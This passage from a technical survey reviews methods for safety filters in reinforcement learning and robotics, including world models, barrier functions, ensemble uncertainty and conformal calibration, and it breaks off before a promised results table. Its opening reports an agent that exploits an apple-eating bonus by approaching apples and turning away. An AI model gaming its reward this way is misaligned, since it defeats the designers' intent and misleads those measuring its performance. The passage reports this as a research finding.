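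Many of the remaining problems came from the world model. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long imagined sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. The agent also learned to exploit a bonus that the researchers had added for eating apples. The bonus depended on the predicted reward rising and then suddenly dropping, so the agent could collect it by approaching an apple and turning sharply away without eating it.

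These problems also kept the researchers from confirming that an agent was safe before using it. Their world model did not stay accurate for a whole episode, so they chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the real test environment, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real-world task. Planning was also slow, with a 15-second episode taking about 15 minutes on 50 machines.

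The method works best when danger is visible in advance, as with the edge of a platform. Rahtz and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor and one small movement of the gripper turns a safe state into a failure. People could label imagined drops, but the world model would first have to learn what a drop looks like, perhaps from dropped plastic cups.

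### Learning from failures somewhere else

An agent can fail as often as it needs to in a simulator, but it may not learn to avoid the same kind of danger in a place it has never seen. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, using small grids that each contained one goal and one square of lava. They trained a standard agent until it performed well on a limited number of grids, then gave it one attempt at each new grid. Even after training on 1,000 grids, the agent walked into lava on some of the new ones.

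Averaging the value estimates of nine separately trained agents reduced these catastrophes significantly, and so did adding a classifier that learned from the training failures which actions lead into lava. If the classifier blocked an action, the agent tried its next choice, and if it blocked every action, the episode ended. With more than 100 training grids, agents with this classifier solved fewer new grids than the standard agent, probably because the classifier blocked too many safe actions.

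The researchers then tested CoinRun, a video game in which an agent jumps over lava to reach a coin, and found that combining five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes. In the grids, a dangerous action always leads to lava in one step, but in CoinRun the agent can jump and land in lava several steps later. It cannot change course in the air, so a filter would have to block the jump.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the five agents' value estimates could be used to predict a fall. They combined the average estimate with the spread between the agents' estimates, a measure of epistemic uncertainty. For agents trained on only ten levels, the spread improved predictions one step ahead, when it was probably too late to act. It helped less ten steps ahead, and those predictions were worse overall.

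More recently, *SPiDR* (2025) trained a policy using only simulated experience, with formal safety guarantees. The policy met its safety constraints on two real robots without further training, which is good evidence that safety learned in a simulator can carry over to hardware. However, such constraints usually limit only average violations, so occasional failures remain possible.

A simulator can also teach one filter to enforce many rules. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train a margin critic that receives camera images and a written rule, such as "avoid the milk box". A new rule then doesn't require a new filter. To test whether the filter followed the rule, the researchers drove a simulated robot arm towards either the forbidden object or one that it was allowed to touch:

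| Objects | Touched the forbidden object | Touched the permitted object |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 26% | 74% |
| New | 52% | 60% |

The filter hardly distinguished between forbidden and permitted objects when the objects were new. It did better in a block-stacking task, where it led the arm to pick the right blocks in 82% of trials when two of the three blocks had new colours. But the filter failed in a quarter of trials even with familiar objects, so it is far from reliable enough to prevent a first catastrophe.

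### Learning from safe demonstrations alone

Another approach requires no examples of failure, real or simulated. It assumes that behaviour close to safe demonstrations is safe and treats everything else as dangerous. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) use this approach to build a safety filter in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*.

A control barrier function gives each state s a score B(s), which is positive in a safe region and negative outside it. For a system that moves in steps, every state in the region must have an action that leads to a next state s′ with

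B(s′) ≥ (1 − α) · B(s)

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the score can fall by at most 10% per step, so it never becomes negative. A filter that allows only such actions keeps the machine in the region.

To learn B, the method requires positive scores on the demonstrated states and negative scores in a thin layer around them, which replaces failure examples. The method also checks that each demonstrated state has an action that satisfies the barrier condition. This check requires known equations of motion.

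These checks cover only the recorded states, so the proof also requires a limit on how quickly the score can change. Suppose every demonstrated state has a score of at least 0.2, and the score changes by at most 2 per metre. The score must then be positive within 10 cm of each demonstrated state, so neighbouring states can be at most 20 cm apart. Covering one metre at this spacing takes five states, and covering six such variables takes 5⁶ = 15,625.

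*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to inexact equations and to states estimated from camera images, and demonstrates it in a driving simulator. The guarantee then also depends on known limits on the errors in the equations and in the state estimates, and the second limit is hard to establish for a camera in unfamiliar conditions.

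Filters of this kind can be very conservative. If every driver in the data starts braking 40 m from a wall, a car still travelling at 20 m/s when it is 30 m from the wall is outside the demonstrations, although it needs only 25 m to stop. Experts may choose to demonstrate much less than they could safely do.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) tries to infer what experts were avoiding by comparing their behaviour with that of a controller that pursues the same task without regard for safety. If the controller would cross an area that the experts always go around, the method learns to treat that area as unsafe. It then labels new simulated states as safe or unsafe and trains a barrier function on them. This gives the filter information beyond the demonstrations, but experts may avoid an area for reasons unrelated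 to danger.

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) describes a filter that works directly from images and aims only to keep the machine in familiar states. The paper acknowledges that the filter is not guaranteed to do this. Such a filter also has to recognise unfamiliar states, which is difficult because neural networks can give confident but wrong answers about them.

### Safe behaviour from the wrong reward

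Pessimistic learning can keep an agent close to its data without a filter. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed log, with no chance to try new actions. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the rewards in the log with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. In a one-legged hopping task, the resulting policies often did better than the policy that had produced the data, and they kept the robot upright for longer. The effect also appeared with several other algorithms and dozens of simulated datasets.

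This happens because many offline algorithms cannot check what happens outside the logged data, so they assign low values to actions that lead there. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The worst possible total is −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100, and a fully pessimistic algorithm assigns this value to everything outside the data. If a wrong reward of −0.5 applies at every step, staying within the data forever is worth −50, while leaving after ten steps is worth about −95. The agent therefore stays within the data even though the reward contains no information about safety.

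Pessimism can do better than imitation because it accounts for outcomes many steps ahead. In the hopping data, recordings stopped when the robot fell. An imitator may copy an action that leads to a fall because the action appears in the log. A pessimistic learner avoids that action because the recording ends soon afterwards, and the learner assigns a very low value to whatever follows.

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the chance of the agent leaving the dataset shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. The dataset must cover the behaviour of a good policy so that the agent can stay within it. If the dataset contains only safe states, an agent that stays within it is safe whatever the rewards are.

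The protection fails if the log also covers unsafe behaviour. If recording continued while the robot lay on the ground, lying there would count as familiar, and a reversed reward could make falling the best choice. Li and colleagues warn that broad, exploratory data can make a policy more sensitive to wrong rewards. ReQueST, by contrast, needs broad data for its world model, and the agent then has to learn from people's labels which parts to avoid. Data can also be so biased toward the wrong behaviour that even the correct reward does not produce a good policy.

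### Inventing failures

Engineers often know how a task can go wrong, so they can create examples of failure without waiting for accidents. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) does this with a world model that generates video from a robot's actions. The method takes a successful run and changes the actions so that the gripper closes late, grips weakly, opens at the wrong time or moves to the wrong place. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, then compares the generated video with the original to check that the task fails and the video looks realistic.

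*Guardian* (2025) generates mistakes in a robot's plan and movements and uses them to train a vision-language model to detect failures. Adding this detector to a robot system improved task success in simulation and on real robots. The failures are mostly ordinary ones, such as a missed grasp, so the result is only indirect evidence about predicting catastrophes.

*FailureGen* (2026) measures how much generated examples help a failure detector. It takes the robot's motion from a recorded failure, inserts it into a successful run and generates a video of the result. A detector trained only on real data found 28 of 36 failures. Adding generated videos to the training data raised this to 33 and increased average precision from 0.41 to 0.51. The method needs real failures, both as a source of motions and to train its world model, so it can turn a few accidents into many examples but cannot generate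 any if no failure has been recorded.

A world model trained only on successful runs has to extrapolate to predict what a failure looks like. If it wrongly shows a glass surviving a fall, for example, a detector trained on its videos may learn to classify drops as harmless.

### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models have seen many accidents in their general training data, so they might recognise a danger that is missing from a robot's own log. Tabbara and colleagues tested this with 11 models, using 250 images of failures and 250 of safe states from simulated robot tasks. Each image combined two camera views, and the prompt named the objects that the robot must not disturb. These are some of the results:

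| Model | Failures recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% |

Gemini had the best overall accuracy but missed 44% of failures. Its false alarms would also be a problem in deployment, where failures are rare. In a hypothetical run of 10,000 images with 100 failures, its error rates would produce 56 correct alarms and about 475 false ones. The researchers judged the models too unreliable to define failure for their filter, so they trained the filter with object positions from the simulator.

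Qwen3-VL-8B detected none of the failures, but the failure-synthesis study uses the same model to check its generated clips. Checking clips is easier because the model is given a whole clip and a successful run for comparison, whereas a single image may not show that an object has moved.

In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) had three open models classify 34,912 recorded frames from real mobile robots as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Across 96 combinations of model, input type and number of past images, the best overall accuracy was 73.4%, barely above the 71.6% achieved by always answering "safe". No combination recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 out of 1,419.

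Part of this failure may come from how the researchers defined "unsafe". A frame counted as unsafe if, for example, a pedestrian was within 0.6 m, but the prompt described this only as "extreme proximity". A model that answered "potentially unsafe" for such a frame would have been marked wrong, though its answer could still have made the robot slow down. Adding distance and motion readings to the images raised the share of potentially unsafe frames that one model, Qwen2.5-VL, recognised from 31% to 50%. All three models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters) and had no training on these robots, so larger or specially trained models may do better.

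## Recognising states outside the training data

A filter with no examples of a danger could still avoid it by recognising that the situation is unfamiliar. Ordinary learned predictors don't check for unfamiliarity. A classifier that separates safe latents from failed ones labels every possible latent, even in regions with no training data, so an unfamiliar latent can fall far on the safe side of the boundary.

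A classifier can also miss a danger because the world model predicts the wrong state. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car whose world model was trained without recordings of the car entering one of two forbidden areas. When the model predicts the result of driving into that area, it wrongly places the car in a safe position elsewhere. The classifier correctly labels the predicted position as safe, but the car would actually be in the forbidden area.

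Planning makes these errors more harmful through model exploitation, a problem that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns about. It affects latent safety filters because the safety Bellman equation takes the maximum over actions. Suppose all ten actions in some state lead to a crash. The model correctly gives nine of them a margin of −1 but wrongly gives the tenth +1. The average is −0.8, but the maximum is +1, so the filter treats the state as recoverable and lets the task policy enter it. The fallback then chooses the tenth action, which leads to a crash.

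### Noise and lack of data

Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as a model gets more data, but noise in the world, also called aleatoric uncertainty, does not. On a road with scattered wet patches, a car's stopping distance varies from one stop to the next, even if the model was trained on a million stops. On a surface missing from the training data, every stop might take the same distance, but the model has no data from which to predict that distance. A filter can allow for noise with a wider safety margin, but the model's estimate of the noise is also unreliable where it has no data.

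An ensemble of networks can help separate uncertainty caused by scarce data from noise, as in UPSi. The networks learn from the same data but start from different random weights, so they often disagree where data is scarce. Each network predicts a mean and a standard deviation, which is its estimate of the noise.

Suppose five networks predict the distance a car needs to stop from 20 m/s:

| Situation | Predicted means (m) | Standard deviation of each (m) | Variance of the means | Divergence |
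|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar road with wet patches | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 4.3 | 0 | 0 |
| New, uniform surface | 24, 27, 30, 33, 36 | 0.5 | 18 | 1.61 |
| New surface with wet patches | 24, 27, 30, 33, 36 | 4.3 | 18 | 0.36 |

The first two rows have about the same overall spread. In the first, all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, so the uncertainty is noise. In the second, each network predicts a different, narrow range, so the uncertainty is epistemic.

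The last column gives the Jensen-Rényi divergence, the measure that Seo and colleagues use. It compares the uncertainty of the combined prediction with the average uncertainty of the individual ones. If all K networks predict the same standard deviation σ, it simplifies to

u = −log[ (1/K²) · Σᵢⱼ exp(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)² / 4σ²) ]

where μᵢ is the mean predicted by network i. For five networks that predict equal noise, it ranges from 0, when they agree completely, to log 5 = 1.61, when their predictions don't overlap. The variance of the means is the same in the last two rows, but the divergence is lower in the third because differences of a few metres matter less when each network already expects that much noise. UPSi's certainty constraint also weighs disagreement against noise.

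### Treating uncertain predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues add this measure to the latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues and call the result UNISafe. They freeze the trained world model and train five small networks (ten for the car) to predict the next latent from the current latent and an action. The networks' divergence u becomes part of the state, and the safety margin becomes

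min{ ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u) }

Here ℓ(z) is the failure classifier's margin for the latent z, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. The combined margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if u exceeds ε. The researchers set ε from held-out recordings so that u rarely exceeds it on familiar transitions.

The safety Bellman equation spreads these margins back to earlier states, so the filter can turn the robot away before it reaches an unfamiliar region. The fallback also learns to avoid actions with uncertain results. In the ten-action example, the fallback would no longer favour the tenth action if the networks disagreed about it. If even the fallback's action exceeds the threshold, the robot halts.

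UNISafe measures the uncertainty of a transition because a predicted latent can resemble the training data even when the prediction is wrong. In one test, where the training data contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures, UNISafe missed 5% of the unsafe states and flagged 7% of the safe ones as unsafe. A version that checked only whether the predicted latent resembled the training data missed 44% of the unsafe states.

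In a second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. The ordinary latent filter missed 30% of unsafe states and UNISafe missed 5%, while false refusals rose from about 2% to 7%, as calculated from the reported balanced accuracy. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe's fallback kept the car safe 82% of the time, while the ordinary filter's fallback did so 63% of the time. A related experiment varied the number of random drives, and the two filters were equally accurate when there were 500. The uncertainty measure therefore helped most when the data covered few failures.

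The researchers then simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. These are results from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
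| UNISafe with variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The version that used the variance of the means had slightly fewer failures but left far more trials unfinished. Seo and colleagues attribute this to its mixing noise with lack of knowledge. Two filters that relied on pessimistic training instead of measuring uncertainty failed in 33% and 41% of trials. The test did not check whether each replaced action was safe, so the unfinished trials are only a rough sign of false refusals.

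The results also depended on the task policy. When that policy imitated safe demonstrations, the ordinary filter raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%. UNISafe cut it to 15%, but the share of unfinished trials rose from 4% to 28%.

The researchers tested UNISafe and the ordinary filter on a real robot arm, which had to remove a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had knocked the tower over. The tower still fell in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with UNISafe. Because every replayed sequence had ended in failure, the experiment doesn't measure how often either filter blocks safe actions. A human operator could still tilt and move blocks with UNISafe running, but the researchers don't report how often it intervened unnecessarily.

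### Planning against plausible bad outcomes

UNISafe avoids regions where the model has too little training data to predict reliably, but it plans for the expected outcome of each action. That can be too optimistic when the same action sometimes works and sometimes fails. Seo and Bajcsy give the example of a robot sliding a fried egg off a spatula, where the result depends on how much oil is underneath.

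Their method, LUCID, adds a second network that looks for bad outcomes. This network shifts the world model's prediction to make the next latent as unsafe as possible, and the safety value becomes

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of min over d of V(z′) }

where d is the shift, called a latent disturbance, and V(z′) is averaged over the next latents the shifted model predicts. The robot's policy and the disturbance network train against each other.

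The disturbance network could make any action look disastrous if it had no limits, so the researchers constrain it in two ways. They restrict how far the shifted probabilities may depart from the original prediction, and they penalise next latents that look unlike the training data. They calibrate both limits on held-out recordings.

They tested the method on a simulated car whose steering sometimes reverses and on one that gets pushed off course:

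| Car | Filter | Misses | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering reverses | Ordinary latent filter | 13.0% | 0.6% |
| | LUCID | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| | LUCID without the familiarity limit | 0.1% | 38.1% |
| Pushed off course | Ordinary latent filter | 33.7% | 0% |
| | LUCID | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| | LUCID without the familiarity limit | 0% | 75.9% |

The third and sixth rows show why the imagined outcomes must be plausible. In a simulated task, an arm tilted one block to slide another off it, with varying friction and weight. LUCID cut failures from 54% to 19%, while the ordinary filter did not reduce them. Without the familiarity limit, the arm never completed the task. LUCID also helped when the physics stayed fixed, probably because the camera could not show small differences in the blocks' positions. On the real egg task, LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

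LUCID can only search among outcomes the world model has learned to represent. If the recordings contain no eggs landing upside down, the model may never generate that outcome. LUCID therefore complements an uncertainty measure such as UNISafe's but cannot replace it.

### Predicting where a world model hallucinates

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, look for signs of error in the world model itself, without training an ensemble. They define a hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but departs from reality, and they describe three kinds. The model may misrepresent its observations, for example by replacing the walls of a new maze with those of a familiar one. It may predict much the same future whatever the agent does. A longer prediction may also include an impossible event, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play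 after a point.

The researchers trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals:

- how much a predicted latent changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes it again
- how much the prediction keeps changing during the last steps of its computation
- how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random numbers

All three signals are divided by the amount of movement in the scene, because fast scenes raise them. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the prediction error. The signals also identified the tasks on which the model ignored actions, with scores of 0.87 to 0.89, and those on which its predictions diverged, with scores of 0.92 to 0.94 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The amount of movement alone scored 0.80 for ignored actions and 0.93 for divergence, so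 the signals added little for divergence.

Each signal also has weaknesses as a safety measure. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns that networks that compress and reconstruct their input can reproduce unfamiliar inputs accurately, which could keep the first signal low. Predictions made with different random numbers may also vary because the environment is noisy, so the third signal doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty alone. Hansen and Wang did not test the signals in a safety filter.

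### When the networks agree and are wrong

Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. They also receive the same latent, so none of them can detect a danger that the encoder omits.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on a simulated car that crossed a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement was about the same inside and outside the patch and stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The networks were still making the predictions that had been right on normal ground.

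Disagreement can also fall during a long prediction while the error grows. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that imagined sequences in a widely used kind of latent world model drift towards regions well covered by the training data, where the ensemble agrees even though the real environment has moved to a different state. A filter most needs disagreement to track error when a policy tries something new, but *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation between the two of only 0.027 for random actions, compared with 0.678 for actions from the task policy.

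Some evidence favours ensembles. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that disagreement in a robotic world model still tracked error among predictions made the same number of steps ahead, with correlations of at least 0.58. A follow-up on newly trained models failed one of its preset criteria, but it had only four independent samples. UNISafe encodes a new camera image at every step and checks only the next transition for disagreement, so the drift that Berger and colleagues describe should mainly affect the training of its safety value.

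A filter can also compare each prediction with what the camera shows next. Cao and Bansal use the difference to adjust how cautious their filter is, and it intervened in time on the slippery patch. They also tested both filters on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. UNISafe prevented many failures when the arm made a sudden throwing movement, which its ensemble flagged as unfamiliar. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, however, the best of the earlier filters prevented only half as many failures as Cao and Bansal's. Measuring prediction error reveals mistakes that an ensemble misses, but only after the world model has made a wrong prediction.

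### Unfamiliar but harmless

A situation outside the training data may still be safe. In the obstacle test, Seo and colleagues had to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the area shown in the image, because the filter would otherwise have treated driving away from the obstacle as a failure, even though the car was safe there. This required the car's true position, which a filter that receives only images would not have.

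Cao and Bansal found a similar problem with a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they changed the model's timing or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures of any filter they tested, but it kept classifying states as unfamiliar and the arm often stalled.

One reply is that disagreement measures whether the networks can predict what happens next, not whether the scene looks new. When Seo and colleagues changed the colour of the Jenga block, disagreement stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working. When they changed the scene much more, the robot halted. This shows that UNISafe tolerates some harmless changes, but they tested only a few scenes and did not measure the rate of false refusals. A familiar state can also be unsafe, since it can contain a kind of harm that nobody labelled.

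### Learning while avoiding the unknown

A filter that blocks every uncertain action keeps the agent from collecting the data that would make those actions predictable. Blocking only the most uncertain actions reduces this problem, because the agent can still collect data on the less uncertain ones. Under UPSi's restriction, for example, agents still learned three simple simulated tasks.

The uncertainty measure can also show where more data would be most useful. Hansen and Wang used their first warning signal to choose actions whose results the model was likely to hallucinate, collected 50 runs this way on each of ten new tasks, and retrained the model on them. A planner using the retrained model scored 0.325 out of 1, compared with 0.276 before retraining, 0.228 with data from random actions and 0.362 with data from experts or people playing freely. Each score averages only three trials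 per task, but they suggest that data chosen this way is more useful than random data.

Collecting data this way means deliberately seeking out the actions that UNISafe would block. Hansen and Wang could do it safely because all their tasks were simulated. On a real machine, it requires a setting where failure does little harm, or a person who can intervene in time.

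## Setting the blocking threshold with conformal calibration

Safety critics, failure classifiers and uncertainty measures such as UNISafe's output a score, and a designer has to decide which scores should block an action. The scores give little guidance, since a critic's discounted score is not a probability of failure. Conformal calibration uses held-out hazards to set the threshold so that the filter misses at most a stated share of new ones. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) used it to provably limit false negatives in robot warning systems, such as an alert for a driver when another car comes too close. The limit depends on an assumption that filters tend to violate in use.

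### From held-out hazards to a threshold

Mootz and colleagues describe the procedure for a filter that runs on a latent, but it works for any score that is meant to rise with danger. The designer chooses δ, the highest acceptable miss rate, and then follows these steps:

1. Set aside n hazards that played no part in training the predictor.
2. Score each hazard and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
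3. Compute k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold.
4. In use, refuse every action that scores at least as high as the threshold.

With nine hazards and δ = 0.2, k is 2. If the two lowest scores are 0.35 and 0.48, the threshold is 0.48, and the filter would have let through one of the nine.

Mootz and colleagues tested the procedure in a simulation in which a planner steers a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. The fallback is to brake. They set aside 600 episodes of random actions and took one hazard from each of the 598 that contained a suitable one. For δ = 0.02, the formula gives 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, which rounds down to 11, so the threshold is the 11th smallest score. On new episodes, filters built on three different latents missed 1.8% to 2.1% of hazards.

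If k rounds down to zero, no score in the list is low enough, and the filter would have to block everything. For δ = 0.02, this happens with fewer than 49 hazards.

### Why the bound holds

The proof assumes that the n calibration scores and the score of a new hazard are exchangeable, meaning that every order of these n + 1 scores is equally likely. This is true if all the hazards are independent draws from the same distribution and the designer fixed the predictor before seeing any of them.

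The filter misses the new hazard only if the hazard scores below the threshold. At most k − 1 calibration scores are below the threshold, so a missed hazard must be among the k lowest of all n + 1 scores. The new hazard is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The chance of a miss is therefore at most k / (n + 1), which is at most δ. In the maze, this bound is 11/599, or 1.8%.

This argument depends only on the order of the scores, so the limit on misses holds even for a poor classifier, though the filter refuses more actions. If a classifier outputs random numbers, the procedure sets a threshold that about 98% of them exceed. The filter then catches about 98% of hazards but also refuses about 98% of safe actions. If the classifier gives every action the same score, the filter refuses everything.

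The calibration hazards must not be used to train the classifier. A classifier trained on them would probably score them higher than new hazards, so the threshold would be too high and the filter would miss more new hazards.

### What a 2% miss rate leaves open

The 2% is an average over the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. An unlucky set contains too many easy hazards, whose high scores raise the threshold. With 598 independent hazards and no tied scores, about 35% of calibration sets produce a filter whose true miss rate is above 2%, though rarely above 3%. A designer who wants more certainty can lower the threshold. Using the 7th smallest score instead of the 11th keeps the true miss rate below 2% for about 95% of calibration sets.

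The calibrated miss rate is also an average over all kinds of hazard. In the maze, the filter that used the planner's own latent missed 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those caused by the block, because the encoder had dropped the block from the latent. Few hazards involved the block, so these misses hardly affected the overall rate. A filter with a separate encoder trained on safety labels had almost the same overall miss rate but missed only 2.9% of block hazards. Calibrating separately for each kind of hazard would expose the difference, but someone would have to name the kinds and collect enough examples of each.

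The bound also applies to one hazard at a time. If the task policy proposes 50 independent hazards and the filter misses each with probability 2%, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A smaller δ would lower this chance but require many more held-out hazards.

The bound covers misses but not failures of the fallback. Mootz and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the ball recoverable with the stated probability, but they assume in the proof that braking from a recoverable state always succeeds.

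### How use breaks exchangeability

Training changes the task policy, which changes the hazards the filter meets. In the race track example, calibration on the untrained policy would correctly give a miss rate of 1%, but that figure would be useless once the policy found the one unblocked corner. A fixed policy may also differ from the one that produced the calibration data. For example, Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and then ran a planner, and they left extending the bound to the planner's actions for future work.

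Steps within an episode also depend on each other. A car heading for a wall may propose ten hazards in a row with nearly the same score, and these contain much less information than ten hazards from separate drives. Taking one hazard per episode solves this problem in the calibration set, but in use the filter still encounters runs of similar hazards and may miss a whole run.

When the filter brakes or steers away, the machine reaches states that it would not have reached without the filter. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) calls this closed-loop distribution shift and describes it in a robot that detects obstacles with a camera system. Calibrating the system changes the robot's path, so the robot sees obstacles from new angles, where the calibration may no longer hold.

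### Calibrating on 25 crashes

One way to handle dependent steps is to count whole runs instead, as Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) do in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. A person watches the robot and stops it when it first becomes unsafe, so each failed run contributes one state. For every new state, the program subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest failure state, and raises an alarm if the result is below a threshold.

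The system misses a failing run only if it raises no alarm at any step, including the last. The last state is drawn from the same distribution as the stored failures, so a bound on the probability of missing that state also bounds the probability of missing the whole run.

The method also avoids setting aside failures for calibration, because it compares each stored failure with the others and takes the threshold from those scores. Strictly, the comparison should also include the new state, but leaving it out can only raise the threshold, which causes more alarms and keeps the bound valid. With 25 failures, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%.

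Feldman and colleagues tested conformal calibration on a simulated drone whose controller did not know where the obstacles were. The drone crashed in 52% of the demonstration flights. With an alarm calibrated on 25 crashes and a permitted miss rate of 20%, it had no collisions in 50 test flights.

An alarm alone doesn't get the drone to its goal, so they also tried several ways of changing its behaviour. These are the results of 50 flights each, with a permitted miss rate of 10% where the method uses the calibrated region:

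| Controller | Flights with a collision |
|---|---|
| Original | 52% |
| Safety critic with a recovery policy | 50% |
| Original, forbidden to enter the flagged region | 32% |
| Original, penalised for entering the flagged region | 30% |
| Original until an alarm, then steering towards a past safe flight | 14% |

Forbidding the flagged region moved the collisions to the corners of the obstacles, just outside that region. The calibration covered only the original controller's crashes, so it gave no information about these new ones. The last method leaves the original controller unchanged until the first alarm, so the calibration stays valid until then. After the alarm, safety depends on whether the drone can reach the safe path in time.

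Feldman and colleagues also use an existing result to limit the damage from distribution shift. If ε is the permitted miss rate and N the number of stored failures, the true miss rate is at most

ε + (N / (N + 1)) · (2d − d²)

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions of failures give to any event. With N = 25 and ε = 0.05, a shift of d = 0.1 raises the limit from 5% to 23%.

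One experiment used calibration failures only from flights that started in one half of the room. The miss rate rose sharply as more test flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the calibration data came from the other half, the miss rate stayed near 5% regardless of the mix of test flights. A calibration set can therefore still work when the frequency of each kind of failure changes a lot, as long as it contains every kind.

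### Margins around predicted pedestrians

Conformal calibration can set a safety margin instead of a blocking threshold. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) uses it this way for a robot that moves among pedestrians. One network predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next seven steps, or 0.7 seconds. The researchers measured its errors on 1,000 held-out runs and drew a circle around each predicted position, with a radius larger than most of those errors. A second network learned to follow the task policy's planned path as closely as possible while staying out of the circles.

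In 1,000 simulated runs with four pedestrians, the filter cut collisions from 49 to 10 and time-outs from 14 to 8. The robot took an average of 8.3 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 7.5 without the filter. When the researchers fitted a bell curve to the errors instead, the robot kept farther away from the pedestrians and took about 10 seconds.

Strawn and colleagues state a guarantee that collisions occur in at most 1% of runs. To cover all 80 steps of a run, they divide the 1% by 80, which leaves 0.0125% per step. At that level, the procedure needs at least 7,999 calibration runs, and with 1,000 it returns an infinite circle. The circles in the tests were finite and contained 99% of the true positions, so they seem to match a 1% error rate per prediction, which is a much weaker guarantee. The second network also learns to avoid the circles only approximately.

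The guarantee also assumes that the robot doesn't affect how pedestrians move. In partial support of this assumption, the researchers show that prediction errors were similar whether the simulated pedestrians passed close to each other or a few metres apart. Real pedestrians may still react to the robot, since someone who crosses in front of a slow robot may wait for a fast one.

### Adjusting the margin during use

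Adaptive conformal inference recalibrates after every step. The program makes a prediction, sees what happens and checks whether the error was larger than the current margin. It then updates the level from which it computes the next margin:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, λ controls the speed of adjustment, and errₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. The margin is large enough to cover a share 1 − αₜ of past errors, so lowering αₜ widens it.

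With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each excess error lowers αₜ by 0.04 and every other step raises it by 0.01. Four steps without an excess error therefore offset one step with one, so in the long run about one step in five has an excess error. Excess errors cannot stay more frequent than this, because αₜ would eventually fall below zero, where the margin is infinite and no error can exceed it. For these settings, the general bound allows an average excess error rate of up to 37% over the first 100 steps and about 22% over the first 1,000.

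The result does not require exchangeable data, so it still holds when the task policy changes or the filter affects the data. But it controls the long-run average error rate, not the chance of error at each decision. A run of 1,000 steps with 200 excess errors meets a 20% target even if all 200 occur while the car is approaching a wall.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply this method to a safety critic. After each step, the program recomputes the last action's safety value from the new camera image. If the critic's original score was too optimistic, the filter demands a wider margin before it lets the task policy act. They tested it on a simulated car that had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles. The figures are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

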